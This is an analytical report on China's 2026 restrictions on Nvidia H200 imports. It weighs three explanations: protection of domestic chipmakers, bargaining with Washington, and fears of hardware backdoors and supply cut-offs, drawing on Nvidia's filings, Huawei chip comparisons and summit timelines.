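The orders were weaker evidence of Chinese approval than Huang suggested, because at least one company was relying on Nvidia's word that it could place them. Huang had said in January that Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign that Beijing had agreed. In March, a source at a Chinese company told Reuters that Nvidia had said they could now place orders, but the source did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval. LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says* also carried another source's statement that Beijing had granted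 licences for many customers.

### What Nvidia told its investors

Nvidia was more cautious in its financial reports than Huang was in public. In its annual report, published in late February, the company wrote that it had a US licence to ship "small amounts" of H200s to specific Chinese customers. It had earned nothing under the licence so far and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. The company forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

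Nvidia again left China out when it forecast $91 billion in May, two months after Huang had announced the restart. It did the same in August, although the first H200s had shipped by then (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Nvidia may still have expected some sales there. Investors punish companies that miss their forecasts, so it had good reason to exclude revenue that either government could block.

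Nvidia's clearest confirmation that Beijing had intervened is in its August quarterly report. The company wrote that it had US licences for the H200 but that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government", and that it had been unable to sell everything the licences covered. This statement carries more weight than an anonymous quotation because a company can face legal action for misleading its investors. But Nvidia did not date the restrictions or mention customs, so the statement supports the January reports only in general terms.

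In the same document, Nvidia disclosed that weak demand had led it to take a $0.4 billion charge between late January and late July for H200s it did not expect to sell and components it had already committed to buy. That is small compared with the value of its stock. The $19 billion figure is what 700,000 chips would sell for, but companies normally record stock at what it cost to make. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. If the H200 earns a similar margin, the stock cost roughly $4.7 billion, and the charge is less than a tenth of that.

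The H20 had cost Nvidia far more. When Washington began requiring licences for that chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, and it later earned only about $60 million under the licences it received. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it had few other customers for it. The company could sell the H200 in other markets, which probably explains much of the difference.

Sales to China remained very small through the summer. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, Hopper chips shipped to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, equivalent to fewer than 33,000 chips at $27,000 each.

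Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China rose sharply to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If all of the chips were H200s sold at the reported price, that was about 89,000 chips, far too few to account for the roughly 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. The sales were also worth less than 5% of the orders that Reuters had reported in December. They made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. But Nvidia had not included any of them in its forecast, and they accounted for almost a third of the amount by which revenue exceeded the forecast's midpoint of $108 billion.

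Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, the finance chief, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to a Reuters article in The Express Tribune. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, again with none from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

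## The view that Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers

Beijing gave no official reason for the January instructions, so outsiders have had to infer its motive. The most common explanation is that officials wanted Chinese technology companies to spend their money on domestic chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that China's central government had not let companies buy the H200 "because they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* reports that he had said the same at a House hearing in late February.

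Lutnick was defending a policy that had alarmed members of Congress, and saying that Beijing was refusing the chips helped his case. He also began his answer with "My understanding", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*, so he may have been giving his own inference. In May the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) published a letter pressing him for clearer answers about licences and shipments, but not about Beijing's motive.

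In *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*, a July report for The Information, Liu also wrote that Beijing had withheld permission "out of protection for domestic chipmakers".

### Why Chinese chipmakers would need guaranteed buyers

A chip company has to pay for a design before it sells any chips, so it can invest more if it knows it will have customers. It also needs customers in order to improve its software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature.

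According to the research group Epoch AI, much of Nvidia's software advantage comes from working with leading AI companies, whose demanding workloads expose faults that Nvidia can fix. Huawei could improve CANN in the same way if Chinese AI companies ran more of their work on its chips. A company that buys H200s gives that help to Nvidia instead. It also writes more code for CUDA, which makes switching to Huawei harder later.

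The H200 orders were large enough to threaten the whole domestic industry. Chinese vendors together shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Nori Chiou, an investment manager at White Oak Capital Partners quoted by Reuters, put the H200's computing performance at two to three times that of the best domestic chip.

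Chinese state newspapers have made parts of this argument themselves. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed Chinese commentary on the H200. They found a July 2025 People's Daily interview that warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and called for China to build its own developer tools. In December, Economic Daily pointed out that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists. Wang and Delach read such articles as hinting that Nvidia's presence would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

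### Tying each H200 to Chinese chips

Liu writes in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* that China had no alternative to the H200 when Chinese officials held emergency meetings with technology companies in December 2025. Two sources told Reuters that one proposal at these meetings would require companies to buy a certain ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* describes a variant that would cap a company's Nvidia purchases relative to the domestic chips it had already bought or planned to buy.

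On 7 January, RTÉ reported that The Information expected Beijing to make purchases of domestic chips compulsory. Beijing approved the first orders later that month, before officials had settled the conditions, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, which again mentioned a quota of domestic chips.

None of these reports gives a figure for the ratio. For example, if a company wanted 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, it would spend $270 million. Huawei's Atlas 350 card reportedly costs 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. If Beijing required one Atlas 350 for each H200, the company would have to spend another $160 million.

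Beijing could also require equal computing power instead of an equal number of chips. The Atlas 350 performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its score on the American measure of total processing performance is 1,560 × 4 = 6,240. The H200's score is 15,832, about 2.5 times as high. The company would then need about 25,400 Huawei cards, and they would cost more than the H200s.

| Hypothetical rule | Huawei cards to buy | Cost of the cards | Total with 10,000 H200s |
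|---|---|---|---|
| One card per H200 | 10,000 | $160 million | $430 million |
| One card per H200, with 6,000 earlier purchases counted | 4,000 | $64 million | $334 million |
| Equal computing power | about 25,400 | about $406 million | about $676 million |

The burden depends on what the company would have bought anyway. If it had already planned to buy 10,000 Huawei cards, the one-for-one rule would cost it nothing. If it had no use for them, each H200 would in effect cost $43,000. The rule might be easier for Alibaba to meet than for its rivals because its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips, although it is not known whether a company's own chips would count.

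A ratio would also limit imports automatically. Under a one-for-one rule, Chinese companies could not import more H200s than the number of domestic chips they bought, so Nvidia's sales could grow only as fast as those of its Chinese competitors.

The proposal is good evidence that officials cared about domestic chipmakers, because the obvious purpose of such a rule is to create sales for them. If officials were worried only about the security of American chips, making companies buy Huawei's chips as well would not address that concern. But Beijing has not published a ratio, and officials can discuss a proposal without adopting it.

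### Training on H200s, inference on Chinese chips

In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's summary of the report. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*, for the South China Morning Post, that the companies would also have to explain why they needed the H200 instead of a domestic chip. The Financial Times had described a similar procedure in December.

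Trivium China (2026) described the plan as a "just enough" approach. Domestic chipmakers would keep the inference market, and the cap on H200s would stop Nvidia from crowding out their efforts to make training chips. Analysts in Feng's article also thought that Beijing was easing a temporary bottleneck in training to buy time for Chinese chipmakers.

This guidance supports the protection view more strongly than Lutnick's testimony does, because it gives Chinese companies an exception for training, the work that domestic chips do worst. But the guidance came six months after the customs order. As Reuters described it in January, the order made no exception for training.

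### How Huawei's chips compare with the H200

Protecting chipmakers does less harm if buyers have a good substitute. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR went into mass production early in the year, and Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for both. Its last row applies the earlier calculation, for a single user of a 70-gigabyte model, to Huawei's chips.

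| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei 950DT | Huawei 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| Maximum word fragments per second | 69 | 57 | 23 |

Both Huawei chips have about half the H200's arithmetic speed, which puts them at a large disadvantage in training. The 950DT comes much closer in memory bandwidth and could be a reasonable substitute for much inference work. The 950PR has only a third of the H200's bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the first step of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, because that step depends more on arithmetic speed.

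The products on sale may be weaker than the table suggests. The Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has 112 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes, because Huawei is short of fast memory.

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is faster than the 950 on paper. But researchers at DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performed only 60% as well as the H100, which has the same processor as the H200, according to McGuire. He found that Huawei did not plan to release a chip more powerful than the H200 until the end of 2027.

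Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 in late 2026. These systems can provide a lot of computing power, but data takes longer to travel between distant chips, and software has to divide the work so that most of it stays among nearby chips. Epoch AI thought connecting more chips could narrow the gap with Nvidia, but found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that it closes the gap.

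Software widens the gap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since won over some Chinese customers by making its software more like CUDA, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*. That should make inference easier to move to Huawei chips than a training run spread across thousands of chips.

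Domestic chips could therefore replace the H200 for much of inference, but not for training the largest models. The July guidance made roughly the same distinction.

### How many chips China can make

Supply is the other half of the question, because a good substitute is of little use if companies cannot buy enough of it. Estimates for 2026 vary with the method:

- In December 2025 McGuire expected Huawei to make one million AI chips in 2026. He started from the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumed continued growth. In a deliberately generous scenario he doubled the figure to two million.
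- Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million by adding up the memory available to Huawei from domestic production, stockpiles and smuggling, and working out how many chips of each type it could support.
- DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast 2.12 million high-end chips from all Chinese vendors, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei accounting for more than half.

Epoch AI's method is the most informative because it identifies what limits production. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total would be 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to obtain, and most of the rest would depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smugglers had brought in.

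Adjusted for arithmetic speed, Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, so the roughly 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the American rule would allow into China would have provided almost as much computing power as Huawei's entire output that year. This explains why Chinese chipmakers might fear the H200 and why Chinese AI companies wanted it so badly.

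Domestic chipmakers gained market share in 2026. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of China's market before the American export controls, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC, which counts units shipped, put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026. Huawei's share reached 28% in the same half-year, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

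凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip subsidiary Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

These gains fit the protection view, but they do not show how much the customs order contributed. The Chinese article attributes Nvidia's decline to both American export controls and growing domestic competition. Huawei would probably have gained on Nvidia even if Beijing had done nothing, because Washington had already blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

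Counting units also overstates the importance of domestic chips. If Huawei's shipments in the first half had the same mix of chips as Epoch AI's estimate for the full year, its 572,000 chips could do about as much arithmetic per second as 335,000 H200s. IDC did not break down Nvidia's 678,000 chips by product, but few can have been licensed H200s, because the first of those reached Chinese buyers in August. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models even as Chinese vendors passed half of the market.

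### What buyers were willing to pay

If domestic chips were good enough, Chinese companies would not pay a large premium for Nvidia's. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, nearly seven times the reported price of Huawei's Atlas 350. The H200 has about 2.5 times the Atlas 350's computing power. Some of the price difference covers the cost of the rest of the server, and some probably reflects the value of Nvidia's CUDA software and faster memory.

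The 6 million yuan figure was an asking price from a single source. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an chose a supplier that offered two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). This is well below the price per chip in the server, though cards and complete servers are not directly comparable. It is still more than twice the $27,000 Nvidia had planned to charge.

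Beijing's restrictions were only one reason prices rose. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) linked the increase to both an American crackdown on smuggling and the customs freeze. Servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Prices for servers with the newer B300 had more than doubled in six months, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Washington does not allow exports of the B300 to China, so the order against the H200 could have raised B300 prices only indirectly, if buyers who could not get H200s bid for B300s instead.

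Chinese companies also kept ordering weaker Nvidia products. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export limits and had a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These cards may threaten Chinese inference chips more directly than the H200 does. If Beijing lets them in on that scale, it will be much harder to argue that its main aim is to protect domestic chipmakers.

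### Whether the costs count against the protection view

Heavy demand for the H200 shows that keeping it out hurt Chinese buyers, but protecting an industry usually hurts its customers. The infant-industry argument in economics is that a government should accept higher prices and worse products for some years so that local companies can grow until they no longer need help. Wang and Delach describe the Chinese debate similarly, as a choice between faster progress now and independence later. They also report that Beijing was supporting its chipmakers with subsidies of as much as $70 billion. A government prepared to spend that much might also accept slower progress at its AI companies.

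American policy had given Beijing a reason to protect Chinese chipmakers. Washington had stopped sales of the H20 after Chinese companies had built systems around it, and could do the same with the H200. Economic Daily argued that temporarily relaxing the restrictions would not restore trust.

Chinese chipmakers could sell almost everything they made, which makes it harder to explain why they needed protection. Chiou told Reuters in December that demand for AI computing in China exceeded what local production could supply, and McGuire made the same point about the 910C. An imported H200 would therefore mostly have added to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that advanced foreign chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips,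 Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

The best reply is that officials were thinking about later years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's supply of domestic memory to grow quickly through 2028. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with H200s in 2026 and wrote their software for CUDA, Huawei might have more chips to sell in 2028 but fewer buyers. The restrictions could also help smaller chipmakers immediately. MERICS noted that companies that needed less computing power were moving towards domestic suppliers, who were benefiting from the uncertainty.

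This reply works better for inference than for training. A company that could not get H200s for a large training run in January had no comparable domestic chip to buy, so blocking its order did little for Huawei in the short term and slowed one of China's own AI developers. Protection therefore explains the proposed ratio and the July guidance well, but it does not fully explain an order that initially kept out every H200. McGuire thought China was so short of computing power that its earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

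## The view that Beijing was bargaining with Washington

McGuire also saw the customs order as a negotiating tactic. In the Reuters article that first reported the order, he said Beijing believed that the United States was "desperate to sell AI chips to China" and therefore expected concessions in exchange for approving imports. Reva Goujon, a geopolitical strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, said in the same article that Beijing wanted to see "what bigger concessions they can get to dismantle US-led tech controls". Other analysts linked the order to Trump's planned April visit to Beijing.

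### How refusing a chip could create leverage

In December 2025 Trump offered China a kind of chip that Washington had withheld for three years. If Beijing had accepted at once, he could have treated the chips as a favour and asked for one in return. Because Beijing refused them, Nvidia could earn nothing from the sales, and the US government could not collect its 25%, until Chinese officials let the chips in. The Americans now needed Beijing's permission, and Beijing could ask for something in exchange.

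The tactic works only if the seller is eager and the buyer can wait. Washington showed signs of being eager. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling such chips would discourage Chinese competitors from trying to catch up with Nvidia. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressured his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Some Chinese commentators also saw the seller as eager. One, Xiang, described the offer as Nvidia clearing its inventory and even "trying to save the U.S. economy", according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*.

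"Desperate" is too strong if the motive was money. CNAS estimated that the American rule allowed at most about $23 billion in sales. The government's 25% share would have been about $5.7 billion, or 0.1% of what it collects in a year. The full $23 billion was less than one month of Nvidia's revenue at the rate it forecast in February.

Sacks's argument was a better reason to want the sales, but it also gave Beijing a reason to refuse them. If the purpose of selling H200s was to hold back Huawei, a government that wanted Huawei to succeed would not admit the chips, whatever else Washington offered.

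Beijing's blocking of the H20 in 2025 is the best precedent for the bargaining view. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reported that "as the US loosened the screws on Nvidia, Beijing tightened them." Four months after the blocking began, Trump offered the much faster H200, so Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that refusing the H20 had brought them a better offer.

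But Trump had other reasons to make the offer. Huang had lobbied for months to sell the chip, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. According to ThePrint, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, thought Washington was worried about its supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. And when Beijing refused the H200 too, no better offer followed, and in November 2026 Washington still did not allow exports of Blackwell chips to China.

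### What Beijing might have asked for

Neither Goujon nor McGuire named a specific demand in the Reuters article. The most obvious candidate was access to newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. In October 2025 Trump said that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). Beijing could have asked later, but Blackwell chips would have made Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia, the problem Beijing said it wanted to solve.

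Chipmaking equipment and memory would have suited Beijing better than the H200, because both would help Chinese companies make their own chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The report is good evidence of what Beijing wanted, since a shortage of this memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. But it came four months before Trump offered the H200, so it does not show that Beijing later linked the H200 to the memory controls.

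Beijing also wanted relief from American blacklists, and it had already won some. In November 2025 Washington suspended for one year a rule that had extended its main export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The suspension was part of a trade deal Trump and Xi had reached in South Korea, in which China agreed to lift its controls on rare earths.

Earlier in 2025 the United States lifted new controls on chip design software and aircraft parts during trade talks. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials defended such agreements as necessary to get China to loosen its controls on rare earth magnets. These cases show that Beijing could bargain successfully over technology controls. But its leverage came from withholding materials that American factories needed, whereas refusing to buy chips puts much less pressure on Washington.

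The South Korean deal may also explain why Beijing would have kept any demand private. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had promised to end its retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers. If Beijing had announced two months later that it was blocking an Nvidia chip until Washington made concessions, Washington could have accused it of breaking that promise, so the lack of a public demand is only weak evidence against the bargaining view. Still, no news organisation has reported that a Chinese official offered, even privately, to admit H200s in return for a particular concession.

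### Why the January timing proves little

The customs order came in the same week as the American rule and three months before Trump's planned visit, so it looks like an attempt to gain leverage. But officials who wanted only to protect Huawei would also have acted when American exports were about to become possible, because Beijing had no need to keep H200s out while Washington was still doing so.

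The planned visit is not much better evidence of bargaining. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, so an order issued in almost any month would have come shortly before a summit.

Beijing's next step is harder to explain as bargaining. On 28 January, about two weeks after the customs order, news emerged that it had approved the first purchases. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the approval as a sign of rapprochement before Trump's visit. Washington had made no known concession in between, so if Beijing was holding out for a better offer, it gave up some of its leverage early. But none of the chips arrived for another six months, so Beijing may have made a friendly gesture while keeping control over whether the chips cleared customs.

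### What happened at the Beijing summit

The Iran war delayed Trump's visit, which took place from 13 to 15 May, according to *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (Terzer, 2026). Trump invited Huang to join the delegation at the last minute, which raised hopes of progress on the H200 but also made Washington look eager to sell.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV on 15 May that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" and that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", as Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters. He called admitting H200s a "sovereign decision" for China.

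Trump, by contrast, said that the H200 "did come up" and that "something could happen", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Both statements can be true, because Greer was talking about American export controls, while the obstacle to H200 sales was by then China's own restriction. Trump may also have raised the H200 outside the formal meeting.

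Trump also told reporters on Air Force One that China had not approved the deliveries "because they chose not to, because they want to try and develop their ...". This is the protection view, and it deserves some weight coming from Trump because he had just spent two days with Xi. But he had reason to prefer this explanation, since nobody could blame him for failing to get the chips in if Beijing was refusing them for domestic reasons.

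Greer's phrase was also a sensible reply to a bargaining tactic, whether or not he meant it as one. Beijing gains nothing by refusing a chip if Washington does not ask it to reconsider. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* made the similar point that Greer had put the responsibility for further purchases on Beijing.

The same article says that Washington cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese companies shortly after Trump met Xi on 14 May. At least some of the licences predated the meeting, which weakens the case for seeing the clearance as a concession. Huang had said in March that Nvidia had licences for many customers, and Lutnick had told senators in April that Beijing was the obstacle.

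The summit's published results included little that would have rewarded Beijing for holding out. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) called the outcome "a deal about the need to keep dealing". China's commerce ministry said the two sides had agreed in principle to cut some tariffs and that Washington had promised to work on Chinese complaints about detained dairy and seafood products. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded that the summit had not addressed China's concerns about semiconductor export controls. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang noted that Washington still strictly controlled its best AI chips and advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

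### Whether a deal ended the block

If Beijing was using the H200 to bargain with Washington, it should have let the chip in once it got what it wanted. The table compares the main American moves with what Beijing did about Nvidia's chips.

| Date | American move or joint agreement | What followed for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again | Beijing discourages H20 purchases |
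| December 2025 to January 2026 | Washington offers the H200 and issues its rule | Customs order and purchase guidance |
| Late January 2026 | No known concession | Beijing approves the first H200 orders |
| May 2026 | Limited trade agreements in Beijing | Small deliveries from August |
| September 2026 | Two-month extension of the trade truce | About 600,000 H200s still waiting in Hong Kong in early November |
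| 16 November 2026 | Washington tightens rules on data centres abroad | Nvidia says the next day that it has stopped shipping |

The August deliveries partly fit the bargaining view, because they came three months after the summit. But they were small, and AsiaOne reported that in November Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports. If the May agreements were the deal Beijing had been waiting for, far more chips should have followed.

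Defenders of the bargaining view can answer that Beijing was still waiting for the concession that would have made it lift the block, since none of the three summits produced an agreement on advanced technology. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months. That appeared to push technology restrictions into the next round of talks, along with tariffs and rare earths, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the November meeting in Shenzhen also ended without a new agreement on these subjects. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech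 disputes linger* (2026).

This answer fits the record, but it would fit almost any record in which the two governments kept talking. Waiting also made the H200 less useful as leverage, because Nvidia moved production capacity to newer hardware in March and selling the H200 mattered less to the company as the chip aged.

By November Beijing was mainly trying to prevent new American export controls. A rule Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump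 in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could also reimpose its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended until later that month. Because it could bargain with these minerals, it had less need of the H200.

### Evidence that could separate bargaining from protection

Beijing may have had both motives. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 paper from Goujon's own firm, Rhodium Group, argued that the American plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. That drive would also have strengthened Beijing's bargaining position, because a buyer who is building a substitute can refuse more convincingly than one with no alternative, and loses less if the seller never improves the offer.

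The two explanations differ on what would make Beijing admit the chips. A Chinese negotiating document that stated what Beijing wanted in return for allowing H200 imports would nearly settle the question. Without one, the best test would be an American concession on something Beijing wants more, such as memory or chipmaking equipment. Bargaining would be the better explanation if the H200s in Hong Kong then cleared customs in large numbers, and protection would be the better one if Beijing accepted the concession but still let in only a few chips for training.

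An offer of Blackwell chips would also help show Beijing's motive. If it refused the H200 to get something better, it should buy Blackwell chips freely, but if it was protecting Huawei, it would have even more reason to keep them out.

Nvidia's halt in November could also be useful evidence if its cause were known. If Chinese officials stopped clearing H200s in response to the American rule of 16 November, that would be the clearest known case of Beijing using the chip as leverage. But Nvidia announced the halt only a day after the rule, so it had probably made the decision earlier.

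## The view that Beijing saw a security risk in American chips

Less than six months before the customs order, Chinese officials had publicly questioned whether Nvidia's chips were safe. They worried that a chip might contain a hidden feature that let someone in the United States track it, copy its data or turn it off. They also worried that, even if the chips were trustworthy, Washington could stop the sales at any time because Nvidia must obey American law.

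### The fear of a hidden tracker or off switch

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways into a device that bypass its normal protections, in the H20 chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" was already mature. The regulator cited three laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents.

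Ten days earlier the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had warned that manufacturers could use backdoors in foreign chips to switch on microphones or collect data and send it back. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quoted Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, defending the summons as normal international practice.

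The regulator's statement relied on American comments about Nvidia's chips and American proposals for them, and contained no technical evidence about the H20. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. In May 2025 he and seven other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include location verification in their chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A week before the summons, the Trump administration recommended exploring location checks in its AI Action Plan.

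A location check does not need a backdoor. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. The check reveals roughly where the chip is, but it cannot read the chip's data or turn it off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same distinction. The draft act also prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank. That would hardly reassure a Chinese buyer, since American authorities would decide what counted as due process.

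Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep secret switches out of its chips, because the discovery of one would damage its sales everywhere. But it cannot prove to a suspicious government that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden.

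Open tracking has become more likely since then. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster as saying in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the bill's tracking measures. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported in December that Nvidia had said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Both statements came too late to explain the January instructions, and neither is evidence of a hidden feature.

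### The fear of losing the supplier

The state newspaper Global Times (环球时报) put the second worry most clearly in its November commentary *中国“不买”英伟达芯片，美国人急什么* (2026). The commentary, which did not mention backdoors, argued that companies buying chips look first for stable long-term supply and a supply chain they can control. American controls had spread from the chips themselves to affiliates of restricted companies and then to computing power rented abroad, and the newspaper said this had fundamentally changed how Chinese companies decide what to buy.

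This worry is reasonable, since Washington stopped sales of the H20 without warning in April 2025. Chinese officials used similar language in July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

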